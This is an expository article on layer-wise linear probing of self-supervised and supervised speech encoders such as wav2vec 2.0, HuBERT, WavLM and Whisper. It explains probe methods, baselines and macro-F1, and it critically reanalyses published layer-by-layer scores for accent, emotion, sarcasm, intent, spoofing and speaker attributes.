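# Layer-wise probing of speech models for accent, emotion, sarcasm, intent and speaker traits

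## Speech encoders, their layers, and how a linear probe reads them

A speech encoder is a neural network that turns a recording of speech into a sequence of vectors, which are lists of several hundred numbers that other software can use to transcribe the words, recognise the speaker or classify the emotion. The network is made up of layers, each of which produces its own sequence of vectors for the recording. Layer-wise probing tests what a simple classifier can predict from each layer's vectors. A researcher freezes the encoder's weights, takes the vectors from one layer, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the recording, such as the speaker's accent or whether a remark was sarcastic. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth. This curve is easy to over-interpret because small classifiers can score well for reasons that have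 little to do with the encoder, and most of the method's precautions are meant to address this problem.

### From sound wave to layers

Speech models usually take in audio as 16,000 measurements of air pressure per second. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) passes that signal through seven convolutional blocks, each of which slides a short filter along its input in fixed steps. The steps are 5, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2 positions long, which multiply to 320 measurements, or 20 milliseconds. The blocks therefore output one vector, called a frame, every 20 ms, so a three-second sentence becomes roughly 150 frames. Each frame is computed from about 25 ms of sound.

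The frames then pass through a stack of transformer layers. Each layer recomputes every frame's vector from a weighted mixture of all the frames in the recording, an operation called self-attention, and then applies a small network to each frame separately. The number of frames stays the same, but a vector at the position of one vowel can soon carry traces of the whole sentence. Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021) note in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-Supervised Speech Representation Model* that the information about a property measured in a short stretch of speech can therefore rise with depth because self-attention brings it in from elsewhere, or fall because it has spread over other frames.

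Studies number layers differently. Layer 0 is usually the input to the first transformer layer, as in *WavLM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021), but Pasad and colleagues used it for the output of the convolutional blocks, which comes slightly earlier. Either way, a 12-layer encoder yields 13 sets of vectors, and a study that started counting at 1 would place the same peak one layer higher. Layer 12 is the last layer of a 12-layer model but the middle of a 24-layer one, so it makes more sense to compare models by fraction of total depth.

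Studies usually report a progression from acoustic information in the lower layers, through phones (individual speech sounds), to words in the higher layers. Pasad and colleagues found that this progression partly reverses near the top of wav2vec 2.0, where the vectors become more like the input again.

### Four families of encoder

Most of the probing literature covers four families of speech encoders. Three are self-supervised, meaning they learn from audio without transcripts by predicting hidden parts of it. Wav2vec 2.0 is trained with about half of the frames hidden. For each hidden frame, the network must distinguish the true sound unit from 100 distractors taken from other hidden frames in the same recording.

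*HuBERT* predicts labels instead of choosing among candidates. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) first sorted frames into 100 clusters by their acoustic features and trained the network to predict the cluster of each hidden frame. They then grouped the trained network's middle-layer vectors into 500 clusters and trained again with those as the labels. WavLM keeps this task, but Chen and colleagues mixed noise or a second voice into part of the training recordings, while the network still had to predict the labels of the original main speaker.

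Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet to produce the accompanying transcripts. Whisper has an encoder, which processes the sound, and a decoder, which writes the words. Probing studies of speech representations mostly use the encoder. Unlike the other three encoders, Whisper's starts from a spectrogram (the energy in 80 frequency bands every 10 ms), but a convolution halves the rate, so it also produces one frame per 20 ms.

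| Encoder | Transformer layers × numbers per frame | Training audio |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 12 × 768; 24 × 1,024 | 960 or about 53,000 hours, no transcripts |
| HuBERT | 12 × 768; 24 × 1,024; 48 × 1,280 | 960 or 60,000 hours, no transcripts |
| WavLM | 12 × 768; 24 × 1,024 | 960 or 94,000 hours, no transcripts |
| Whisper (encoder) | 4 × 384; 6 × 512; 12 × 768; 24 × 1,024; 32 × 1,280 | 680,000 hours with transcripts |

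None of these training tasks requires the model to identify accent, emotion or sarcasm. Any information about them that a probe finds is a by-product of training, and there is no particular reason to expect it in the last layer. Mohamed, Lee and colleagues (2022) note in their review *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* that hidden layers often suit a later task better than the output does.

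### The probing procedure

Alain and Bengio (2016) named linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, a study of image networks. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine to take readings without disturbing it. Their paper also addresses a puzzle that still confuses readers of layer curves. A deeper layer is computed from the one beneath it, so it cannot contain more information about the input. Formally, if $X \to Y \to Z$ is a chain in which each variable depends only on the one before, then $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$. Yet in ResNet-50, an image classifier, their probes' error fell from 94% after the first residual block to 31% after the last.

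Their answer is that a probe measures convenience. They illustrate it with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the image file in hexadecimal code: the printout holds at least as much information, but nobody could spot the lion in it quickly enough to run. A rising curve in a speech encoder likewise means that a property has become easier to separate with a simple rule. (The inequality also covers only the full set of frames. An average over frames, or one frame alone, really can gain information with depth.)

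*Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues, 2026) shows the whole procedure in unusual detail. It probes Gemma-4-12B, a Google language model that takes in audio frames directly, without a speech encoder. The model therefore doesn't belong to any of the four families, but the steps are the same. The researchers froze the model, ran 4,620 sentences from TIMIT, a corpus of read American English, through it once, and stored the vectors from the input and all 48 layers.

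The next step depends on the label. Phone identity belongs to a moment, so the probe receives single frames. Accent or gender belongs to the whole recording, and since recordings differ in length, the researcher needs one vector of fixed size. Mean pooling supplies it:

$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

where $h_t$ is the vector of frame $t$ and $T$ the number of frames. The average ignores the order of the frames, so a pattern in time survives only if the encoder has already written it into the individual vectors. *Probing in the Wild* (2026), a study of Mandarin sub-dialects, relies on that logic deliberately: its probes for articulation receive one central frame and no neighbours, so any context they exploit must come from the encoder. Whisper adds a complication of its own, because the released software pads short clips to 30 seconds. Averaging over the full output of a three-second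 clip means averaging mostly over padding.

Rahul and colleagues then standardised the vectors, rescaling each of the numbers to zero mean and unit variance. They computed the means and variances on the training recordings only and applied the same rescaling to the test recordings; using all the data would let information about the test set leak into training. The probe itself is a softmax classifier:

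$$p(c \mid \bar{h}) = \frac{\exp(w_c^\top \bar{h} + b_c)}{\sum_{k=1}^{C}\exp(w_k^\top \bar{h} + b_k)}$$

Each class $c$ has an offset $b_c$ and a list of weights $w_c$, one per entry of the vector. For each class, the probe multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the products and the offset. It then picks the class with the largest total. Training adjusts the weights to maximize the probability of the correct labels. This problem is convex, so no layer's probe can get stuck in a local optimum worse than the global one.

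For testing, they divided the recordings into five folds, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and rotated until each fold had been the test set. No speaker appeared in both the training and test sets, except when the task was to name the speaker. This separation is very important for accent, because each speaker has one accent, and a probe trained on some of her sentences can get the others right by recognising her voice. The team fixed the folds before looking at any layer and reused them throughout, so differences between layers could not come from how the data was divided.

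### Scores

Accuracy flatters a probe when one class dominates. Most studies of uneven classes therefore report macro-F1, which starts from the F1 score of each class,

$$F1_c = \frac{2\,TP_c}{2\,TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}, \qquad \text{macro-}F1 = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} F1_c$$

where $TP_c$ counts the recordings of class $c$ that the probe labelled correctly, $FP_c$ those it wrongly put in the class, and $FN_c$ those it missed. Suppose 60% of recordings come from one of nine accents. A classifier that always answers with that accent is right 60% of the time, but its F1 is 0.75 for one class and zero for the other eight, and its macro-F1 is 0.08.

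Speaker verification, the task of deciding whether two recordings come from the same person, is measured by the equal error rate (EER). The system gives each pair of recordings a similarity score and accepts pairs above a threshold as the same speaker. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses, and the EER is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. Guessing gives 50%. On a standard benchmark, Chen and colleagues report an EER of 3.77% with frozen WavLM Large and 9.56% with plain frequency-band features. For continuous quantities such as pitch, researchers fit a linear regression and report $R^2$, the share of the variance it accounts for.

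### How much a small probe can memorise

A linear probe has far fewer parameters than the encoder, but many for the amount of data available. A probe that sorts 768-number vectors into nine accents has 768 × 9 weights and 9 offsets, or 6,921 parameters. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) lists the sizes of the corpora in SUPERB, a widely used benchmark of speech tasks. The emotion corpus IEMOCAP has about 3,500 training recordings and 1,023 to 1,241 test recordings per fold. Fluent Speech Commands, a corpus of spoken commands, has 3,793 test recordings.

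With 768 numbers per recording, a linear classifier can fit any labels on up to 769 recordings, unless the vectors line up in some special way. Its score on a training set that small is therefore uninformative. Alain and Bengio gave the same warning about probes with too many features, and it is the basic reason for testing on held-out recordings.

Held-out scores also need baselines for comparison. A majority baseline always predicts the most common class, which shows how well a classifier can score from class sizes alone. In the study by Rahul and colleagues, this baseline reached a macro-F1 of 0.035 on TIMIT's eight dialect regions, compared with 0.252 for the best probe. They also trained a second probe at every layer on randomly shuffled labels. On phone identity, this probe scored about 0.015, while the probe trained on the true labels peaked at 0.646. Shuffled-label scores well above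 chance would have suggested a leak between training and test data.

The idea behind this check comes from a more demanding version in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), which tested probes for part-of-speech tagging on ELMo, an early language model for text. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary received a random tag and kept it wherever it occurred. A probe could get this right, even on new sentences, by recognising the word and remembering its tag. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between real and control accuracy the probe's selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The hidden layer barely improved accuracy on the real task but made the probe much better at memorising.

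Selectivity also changed the ranking of layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suspected that probes were more accurate on the first layer simply because word identity was easier to read there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controlled baselines but disputes the use of control tasks. A control task always gives "love" the same tag, although in real English the word is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The best possible solver therefore only memorises each word's tag, which makes the task a poor model of language. Despite this objection, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks and selectivity as the way to put probe accuracy in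 context.

Speech studies tend to shuffle labels recording by recording. This is a weaker test than Hewitt and Liang's control task, because shuffled labels have no pattern that carries over to new recordings, so even a probe that memorises well falls to chance. A closer equivalent for accent would assign each speaker a random accent and keep it fixed across all of that speaker's recordings. A probe could then do well by recognising voices, but only if the same speakers appeared in the training and test data. A speaker-disjoint split therefore already provides much of the check on memorisation that a control task provides for text.

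Another comparison is to run the same probes on an untrained copy of the network, because even random layers can make a probe more accurate. In Alain and Bengio's experiment with handwritten digits, passing the images through a network with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Only the part of a curve above the untrained copy's curve can be credited to what the network learned.

### Probes that are not linear

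Many studies use "probing" for classifiers of other kinds. *Categorize Early, Integrate Late* (2026), which covers speech recognisers with 4 to 40 encoder layers, trains separate linear probes for every feature and layer, as Rahul and colleagues did. A common alternative is a network with one hidden layer, like the one that Hewitt and Liang compared with their linear probe. It computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\, g(W_1 \bar{h})\big)$$

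where $g$ replaces negative numbers with zero (the offsets are left out). With a hidden layer of 500 units, such a probe would have 389,009 parameters on the nine-accent task, 56 times as many as the linear one. It can find a class that no flat boundary separates from the rest, and it can do part of the encoder's work itself.

In *What Do Speech Foundation Models Not Learn About Speech?*, Waheed, Atwany and colleagues (2024) also trained neural networks, and alongside them used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no weights to learn. It finds the $k$ training recordings whose vectors are closest to the new recording's and takes a majority vote of their labels. Waheed and colleagues interpret its score as a measure of how useful the raw features are. This is reasonable, but the distance depends on every entry of the vector. If accent occupies a few directions and the speaker's voice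 dominates the rest, the nearest neighbours will be recordings of similar voices, and the vote can fail on a property that a linear probe would read easily. A low nearest-neighbour score is therefore weaker evidence that a property is missing than a low linear-probe score. The choice of probe can also change which layer scores highest, as well as how high the scores are.

### Learned layer weights

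Training a separate probe for each layer is expensive when the classifier or the corpus is large. SUPERB's standard recipe trains one classifier on a mixture of all the layers:

$$\tilde{h}_t = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \alpha^l h_t^l, \qquad \alpha^l \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{l=1}^{L}\alpha^l = 1$$

Here $h_t^l$ is the vector of frame $t$ at layer $l$, and training sets the weights $\alpha^l$ together with the classifier. The mixture gives good results. For speaker identification with the smaller wav2vec 2.0, Yang and colleagues measured 75.2% accuracy with the mixture and 45.6% with the last layer alone.

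Many papers also treat the weights as a measure of which layers hold the information. But a layer whose vectors contain very small numbers needs a large weight to affect the mixture noticeably, so Chen and colleagues rescaled the weights by the size of each layer's vectors before interpreting them. Yang and colleagues equalised the scales before training and then compared the weights with the scores of single layers. The rank correlation was 0.49 for speaker identification, 0.37 for emotion and −0.69 for voice conversion, where the heavily weighted layers tended to score worse. Learned weights are therefore a poor substitute for probe scores, although papers often plot the two in the same way.

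### One best layer, or a range

Abstracts quote the layer where a probe scores highest, but this is among the least stable results. With 49 layers, some neighbouring layers will differ by less than the scatter between folds, so which of them scores highest is a matter of chance. Rahul and colleagues therefore report a near-peak range with each peak, defined as the unbroken run of layers scoring at least 95% of the best score. For gender, the best layer was 8, with a macro-F1 of 0.998, but the range ran from layer 1 to layer 33, so the location of the peak is almost uninformative. Speaker identity peaked at layer 6 with a range of only layers 3 to 8, so the location of its peak is far more informative.

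Picking the best layer also inflates its score if the same test data are used to pick the layer and report the score. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measures this inflation in models of brain recordings. Choosing the layer on separate validation data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst of 36 comparisons. In nine of the comparisons, a middle layer that had appeared to outperform the output then scored below it. The largest remaining advantage also appeared in the untrained copy of the network, so training had not produced it.

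The 95% rule has a weakness too, because it doesn't account for noise or the baseline. In the TIMIT study, dialect region peaked at layer 10 with a score of 0.252, and its near-peak range covered only layers 8 to 10. A layer falls outside that range if it scores more than 0.013 (5%) below the peak, a margin smaller than the standard deviation across folds at the peak (0.023). Ordinary variation between groups of speakers could therefore make dialect region look more sharply localised than it is.

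## Ten properties tested layer by layer in one study

Waheed and colleagues (2024) tested ten properties, including accent, emotion and sarcasm, with the same models and the same two classifiers, so their study is a convenient starting point for comparing them. Later studies mostly test these properties one at a time. The 2024 study's tables give a score for every layer. A few of the trends are far too large to be accidental, but several apparent peaks depend on a handful of recordings.

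### Tasks, models and classifiers

The tasks come from a benchmark with a different purpose. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic-SUPERB*, combined 33 tasks and 22 datasets to test whether speech models can follow written instructions. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic-SUPERB Phase-2*, later expanded the collection to 180 tasks. Waheed and colleagues took ten tasks from the original version:

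| Property | Classes | Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Accent | 9, from American and Welsh to Telugu and Malayalam | AccentDB |
| Dialogue act | 4: question, information, request, commitment | DailyTalk |
| Emotion | 7 | MELD |
| Environmental sound | 10 | ESC-50 |
| Distance to the microphone | 3 | 3D-Speaker |
| Intent | 6, such as activate, deactivate, change language | Fluent Speech Commands |
| One speaker or several | 2 | not named |
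| Sarcasm | 2 | MUStARD |
| Genuine or spoofed (faked) speech | 2 | not named |
| Word stress | 6, numbered 0 to 5 | MIR-SD |

Intent and dialogue act clearly depend on the content of speech, although the aim was to leave out such tasks. Huang and colleagues had also tried a system that transcribed each recording with Whisper and gave ChatGPT only the transcript. It averaged 69.3% on the benchmark's semantic tasks, which include intent and dialogue act, compared with 33.1% for random answers. On a set of paralinguistic tasks it got 22.9%, hardly better than the 21.0% for random answers.

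The models include several versions of Whisper, 24-layer versions of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, two sizes of SeamlessM4T (Meta's speech translation model) and two versions of Qwen2-Audio, an audio-language model from Alibaba. The researchers probed the language model layers of Qwen2-Audio, and both the encoder and the decoder of Whisper and SeamlessM4T.

They trained two classifiers on each layer, a nearest-neighbour vote among the five closest training recordings and a small neural network with 128 hidden units. Neither is a linear probe, so the scores can't be compared directly with those of Rahul and colleagues. They tested both classifiers with stratified five-fold cross-validation, in which each fold has roughly the same mix of labels. The paper doesn't mention keeping each speaker's recordings in a single fold, so the classifiers may have reached some of their accent scores by recognising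 voices.

### Ten curves from one encoder

The table below shows the neural network's macro-F1, in percent, for the 32-layer encoder of Whisper-large-v2. The figure after ± is the standard deviation across the five folds. The near-peak range follows the 95% rule used by Rahul and colleagues.

| Property | Random guess | Layer 0 | Best score (layer) | Near-peak range | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
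| Accent | 9.7 | 86.3 | 95.6 ± 3.8 (22) | 12–30 | 90.1 |
| Dialogue act | 23.6 | 37.9 | 52.4 ± 3.3 (30) | 30–32 | 52.0 |
| Emotion | 11.3 | 18.8 | 25.7 ± 6.7 (1) | 1 | 21.6 |
| Environmental sound | 9.9 | 69.2 | 93.2 ± 2.6 (14) | 10–14 | 93.1 |
| Distance to microphone | 33.5 | 90.1 | 92.1 ± 1.0 (5; layer 6 ties) | 0–14 | 63.3 |
| Intent | 15.3 | 32.5 | 63.7 ± 5.5 (32) | 32 | 63.7 |
| One speaker or several | 49.8 | 86.4 (layer 1) | 99.5 ± 1.0 (9 and others) | 4–32 | 99.0 |
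| Sarcasm | 49.4 | 74.4 | 80.4 ± 6.3 (31) | 29–32 | 77.8 |
| Spoofed speech | 39.8 | 79.5 | 85.7 ± 10.6 (13) | 11–14 | 65.2 |
| Word stress | 12.6 | 25.8 | 42.4 ± 7.3 (31) | 30–31 | 39.8 |

The original table has a row for encoder layer 33, although the encoder has only 32 layers. This row is almost certainly an average over layers, because Waheed and colleagues also tested averaged features, and the distance score jumps from 63.3 at layer 32 to 90.2 in the extra row. A reader who took it for a real layer would conclude that accent peaks at the top of the encoder, at 95.9. The tables for the other models have an extra row too.

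Distance to the microphone has the clearest curve. The score stays between 87.7 and 92.1 up to layer 14, then drops almost steadily, by 29 points in all. The deviations across folds at the two ends are only 1.0 and 3.1. The score also falls in other models, from 95.5 at layer 4 to 63.3 at layer 32 in Whisper-large-v3, and from 97.0 at layer 7 to 71.7 at layer 24 in the English-only Whisper-medium. A distant voice is quieter and has more echo, and both are present in the sound before any transformer layer processes it. Neither helps to identify the words, which may be why the deeper layers keep less of this information. Some of it remains, since the 63.3 in Whisper-large-v3 is still well above the 33.5 for random guessing.

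Intent shows the opposite trend, rising from 32.5 to 63.7 through the encoder, despite a dip from 58.7 at layer 18 to 45.6 at layer 27. It rises further in the decoder, reaching 80.2 at decoder layer 19. The intent of a spoken command is almost entirely in its words, and the decoder transcribes them, so this curve probably shows how easy the words are to read at each depth. Dialogue act also scores best near the top of the encoder.

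Word stress rises from 25.8 to about 42. Stress depends on a syllable's loudness, length and pitch, but a classifier that can identify the word may not need to measure these, because most English words have a fixed stress pattern.

Accent scores 86.3 at layer 0, and the transformer layers add at most nine points. Layer 22 scores highest, but every layer from 12 to 30 is within 5% of it. Environmental sound gains 24 points, mostly by layer 4. Its unbroken run of near-peak layers ends at layer 15, which misses the cutoff by about 0.1. This makes its near-peak range look narrower than it is, since layers 17 to 32 are all above the cutoff.

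Detecting several speakers is too easy a task to reveal differences between layers beyond the first few. Accuracy reaches 99.0% by layer 6 and stays close to that. The task appears to have 200 recordings, so 99.5% would mean one error and 99.0% would mean two.

The emotion scores stay near 20 at every layer, compared with 11 for random guessing. Layer 1 scores highest and is the only layer in the near-peak range, but its lead over layer 2 is only 4.9 points, less than the 6.7-point deviation in its own score across folds.

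Sarcasm has no identifiable peak either. The scores range from 70.9 to 80.4, and the deviations across folds range from 5.4 to 14.3 points. If the folds were the same for every layer, a difficult fold would lower every layer's score, and comparisons between layers would be somewhat more reliable than these deviations suggest. But the best layer should then fall in a similar place in similar models, and it is layer 31 in Whisper-large-v2, 23 in Whisper-large-v3, 7 in HuBERT and 3 in wav2vec 2.0.

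### The classifier shapes the curve

Most of what the neural network needs to identify accent is already available at Whisper's layer 0, where it scores 86.3, compared with 95.2 at layer 26. The nearest-neighbour score more than doubles between the same layers, from 43.5 to 88.7, because recordings with the same accent come to lie closer to each other.

The choice of classifier can also change which layer scores highest. Environmental sound peaks at layer 14 with the network and at layer 32 with nearest neighbours (88.9). For distance to the microphone, both classifiers score best around layer 5, but at layer 32, the end of the encoder, nearest neighbours score 36.4, barely above random guessing, while the network still scores 63.3. Someone who saw only the nearest-neighbour score might conclude that Whisper had discarded the information about distance.

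Waheed and colleagues plot their layer curves from the nearest-neighbour scores, so the plots are a poor guide to what a trained classifier could extract.

### Spoofing, and how few recordings decide a score

For spoofed speech, the nearest-neighbour score is 47.8 at layer after layer of the Whisper decoder, nearly always with a deviation of 0.3. Different layers are unlikely to make different mistakes that happen to give the same score. A classifier that always gives the same answer would explain it. If a share $p$ of the recordings belongs to the class it always picks, its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$ for that class and zero for the other, so

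$$\text{macro-}F1 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2p}{1+p} + 0\right) = \frac{p}{1+p}$$

Setting this to 0.478 gives $p \approx 0.92$. About 92% of the recordings are in one class.

The paper doesn't give the number of recordings or name the spoofing corpus. Dynamic-SUPERB's *SpoofDetection_ASVspoof2015* has 200 recordings, all in a test set, as does its speaker-verification task, *SuperbSV_VoxCeleb1-Test*. With 200 recordings, the split must be 183 to 17, since $183/383 = 0.478$. Each of the five folds then has 40 recordings, and the 17 rare ones can only be spread as three in each of three folds and four in each of the other two. A classifier that never picks the rare class would score 48.1 on the folds with three rare recordings and 47.4 on those with four. The mean is 47.8 and the standard deviation is 0.3, the same as in the table.

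If a fold has three rare recordings and a classifier gets everything else right, missing one of the three lowers macro-F1 from 100 to 89.3, missing two lowers it to 73.7, and missing all three lowers it to 48.1. A single recording can therefore change a fold's score by 11 to 26 points, which explains why the neural network's deviations are so large. They reach 19.5 points in the encoder of Whisper-large-v2 and 21.7 in its decoder.

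The network's best spoofing score, 85.7 at layer 13, is 20 points above its score at layer 32, a difference of roughly one or two missed recordings per fold. The decline may well be real, because all thirteen scores from layer 20 onward are at or below 70.0, and HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 also do best in their first few layers. But neighbouring layers produce similar vectors for the same 17 recordings, so those thirteen scores are not thirteen separate pieces of evidence. The data can't show whether the peak is at layer 1 (84.3), layer 13 or somewhere between them.

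The rarity of one class also explains why the nearest-neighbour classifier fails so completely. The training folds contain only 13 or 14 recordings from that class, and the classifier predicts it only when at least three of a new recording's five closest neighbours belong to it.

Other tasks also seem to have only 200 recordings. The Whisper and SeamlessM4T models have identical scores on every task at the decoder's input, before its first layer, apparently because the vector there is the same for every recording. A classifier can then give only one answer, so its score depends only on the class sizes. The sarcasm scores fit a split of 108 to 92, and the scores for accent, distance and number of speakers also fit a total of 200.

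The network typically had 160 recordings to learn from. Whisper-large-v2's vectors have 1,280 entries, so the network's first layer alone has 163,840 weights, about a thousand for every training recording. A low score may therefore mean only that there were too few examples.

### HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0

For five of the ten properties, this is how the neural network's best score compares with its score at the last layer in three encoders:

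| Property | Whisper-large-v2 (32 layers): best (layer), last | HuBERT (24 layers): best (layer), last | wav2vec 2.0 (24 layers): best (layer), last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accent | 95.6 (22), 90.1 | 97.8 (7), 73.6 | 96.7 (4 and 6), 27.0 |
| Distance to microphone | 92.1 (5 and 6), 63.3 | 89.5 (0 and 2), 65.0 | 86.1 (1), 47.9 |
| Dialogue act | 52.4 (30), 52.0 | 53.5 (20), 47.8 | 58.7 (14), 43.8 |
| Intent | 63.7 (32), 63.7 | 80.2 (20), 74.0 | 87.1 (15), 78.7 |
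| Word stress | 42.4 (31), 39.8 | 46.2 (20), 33.0 | 49.9 (23), 33.0 |

In all three encoders, distance is easiest to decode from the early layers, while properties tied to words are decoded better from later layers. This agreement is more convincing than any single peak because the encoders learned from different data in different ways.

For accent, the three models differ in which layers score best. Their best scores are within about two points of each other, but the near-peak range is layers 12 to 30 in Whisper, 1 to 12 in HuBERT and 4 to 10 in wav2vec 2.0. In wav2vec 2.0, the accent score then falls to 27.0 at the last layer, a drop far larger than the fold deviations. Someone who tested only the last layers would conclude that wav2vec 2.0 hardly represents accent, even though a layer a quarter of the way up scores as well as any layer in Whisper.

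The wav2vec 2.0 encoder also scores more than 20 points higher than Whisper's encoder on intent, even though only Whisper was trained on transcripts. Emotion scores are low throughout, ranging from 19.3 to 24.6 for wav2vec 2.0 and from 18.2 to 28.4 for HuBERT.

The larger SeamlessM4T model has very low scores for almost everything. Its encoder's best score for intent is 36.7, while the medium version reaches 93.5 at its last encoder layer. Waheed and colleagues take this as a sign that bigger models don't improve uniformly. However, this is a translation model whose decoder gets the speech through the encoder, so the encoder must represent the words of a short command somewhere. A mistake in extracting or averaging the vectors seems a more likely explanation.

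### The paper's conclusions and its tables

Waheed and colleagues conclude that Whisper's deeper layers improve the harder tasks without hurting the easier ones, but in their own results this doesn't hold for distance to the microphone. The exception is easy to miss in the average across all ten properties, which only moves from 68.0 at layer 12 to 66.6 at layer 32 because gains on some properties offset losses on others. They also call Qwen2-Audio stable across layers, but in its instruction-tuned version, accent scores drop from 78.6 at the language model's input to 32.3 at layer 28, while intent scores rise from 78.5 to 95.7 by layer 14.

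They also suggest that simple tasks can rely on early layers while complex tasks need later ones, counting tasks with more classes as more complex. This doesn't fit the results well either, because accent has nine classes and is easy to read at layer 0, while dialogue act has four and does best near the top. The number of classes predicts the curves less well than whether the answer lies mainly in the sound or in the words.

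The claim that emotion and stress are difficult for these models to capture may be true but is unproven. About half of the emotion recordings seem to belong to a single class, which leaves around 100 for the other six combined, and macro-F1 weights all seven classes equally. A score near 20 could mean that the encoder lacks the information or that the classifier was trained on too few examples of fear or disgust.

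The paper's comparison with simple acoustic features would help settle such questions, but its columns appear to be out of order. The dialogue-act column contains 47.8 ± 0.3, which is the score a classifier gets on the spoofing task by always giving the same answer. MFCCs (a compact description of the spectrum), the best of the simple features, are listed as scoring below 30 on detecting several speakers, where guessing gives about 50. The table therefore can't serve as a baseline for any single property. The average doesn't depend on the order of the columns, though, and it supports the claim that most models beat MFCCs. The network averages 52.6 with MFCCs and 68.0 with layer 12 of Whisper-large-v2.

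Finally, the researchers tested the models that can produce text without training a classifier. They gave each model the recording and a written question, and counted the option with the highest probability as its answer. The best average was 27.6, for Qwen2-Audio, compared with 25.5 for random guessing, although the abstract reports that some models perform well on various tasks in this setting. The wording of the question sometimes made a large difference. On detecting several speakers, Qwen2-Audio scored 84.0 with one prompt and about 33 with the other two, the score a model gets by always giving the same answer. SeamlessM4T-medium had identical scores with all three prompts.

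The paper reports that these direct answers correlate with the quality of the representations, but gives no coefficient. The two can still differ greatly for a given property. When asked directly about accent, Whisper-large-v2 scored between 5.5 and 10.0, no better than chance, although the network scored 95.6 when predicting accent from Whisper's encoder. Whisper was trained to transcribe and translate speech, not to answer questions about it, so its wrong answers are weak evidence about what its layers contain.

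## Speaker identity, gender and pitch

The ten properties that Waheed and colleagues tested do not include speaker identity, gender or pitch. Chiu, Fung and colleagues tested all three in 11 self-supervised models in *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (2025). Pitch and speaker identity were easiest to read from early layers and speaking rate from late ones, while gender was easy to read from almost every layer. The exact peak layers are much less certain than these broad patterns, because every test score is based on 200 recordings.

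### Eleven models on one corpus

The recordings come from TextrolSpeech, a dataset that Ji, Zuo and colleagues (2023) assembled to train speech synthesisers to follow written descriptions of a speaking style. It holds 330 hours of English from 1,324 speakers, taken from the audiobook corpus LibriTTS, the multi-speaker corpus VCTK and five collections of emotional speech. Chiu and colleagues trained on 212,400 recordings, validated on 23,603 and tested on 200.

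They averaged each layer's vectors over time and trained a separate network for each property, with one hidden layer of 500 units. Besides wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, they tested UniSpeech-SAT, a related model whose training includes a speaker-aware task. Gender has two classes. Pitch, tempo (speaking rate) and energy (loudness) each have three classes (low, normal and high), which Ji and colleagues defined from the distribution over the whole corpus. The study also covers emotion, which mostly peaked in the middle layers.

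Each cell below gives the peak layer and its validation accuracy in percent. Layer 0 is the output of the convolutional blocks. On the 200 test recordings, accuracy at the peak layers ranged from 76 to 100% for speaker, 99 to 100% for gender, 93.5 to 96% for pitch, 84.5 to 89.5% for tempo and 68.5 to 77% for energy.

| Model (layers) | Speaker | Gender | Pitch | Tempo | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
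| wav2vec 2.0-Base (12) | 9 (81.6) | 3 (99.1) | 0 (92.8) | 9 (82.2) | 3 (69.5) |
| HuBERT-Base (12) | 4 (71.7) | 3 (98.7) | 0 (92.0) | 11 (82.2) | 11 (66.0) |
| UniSpeech-SAT-Base (12) | 0 (81.3) | 7 (98.2) | 1 (92.3) | 11 (83.9) | 2 (67.2) |
| UniSpeech-SAT-Base-Plus (12) | 0 (77.9) | 3 (98.9) | 0 (92.5) | 11 (86.5) | 1 (67.2) |
| WavLM-Base (12) | 0 (81.8) | 4 (99.0) | 0 (92.0) | 10 (85.8) | 1 (69.7) |
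| WavLM-Base-Plus (12) | 0 (83.6) | 5 (98.8) | 0 (92.3) | 10 (87.6) | 1 (72.0) |
| wav2vec 2.0-Large (24) | 5 (94.9) | 18 (99.4) | 0 (93.0) | 15 (86.4) | 2 (70.5) |
| HuBERT-Large (24) | 3 (95.2) | 3 (99.1) | 1 (92.7) | 24 (85.7) | 3 (68.3) |
| UniSpeech-SAT-Large (24) | 4 (96.5) | 5 (99.1) | 0 (92.3) | 24 (86.4) | 3 (68.4) |
| WavLM-Large (24) | 4 (98.6) | 2 (99.2) | 1 (93.3) | 15 (82.2) | 7 (67.8) |
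| HuBERT-XLarge (48) | 7 (95.5) | 8 (99.1) | 0 (92.1) | 48 (87.7) | 12 (67.1) |

Pitch is easiest to decode at layer 0 or 1 in every model. Speaker identity peaks between layers 0 and 7 in ten of the eleven models; the exception is wav2vec 2.0-Base, where it peaks at layer 9. Tempo peaks about 60% of the way up or later in every model. A late peak makes sense for tempo because averaging a recording's vectors discards the number of frames and the boundaries between speech sounds. A probe can therefore recover the speaking rate only if individual frames already contain information about it, and the later layers are the ones that represent phones and words.

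### What 200 recordings can settle

If a probe's true accuracy is $p$, its measured accuracy on $n$ recordings has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

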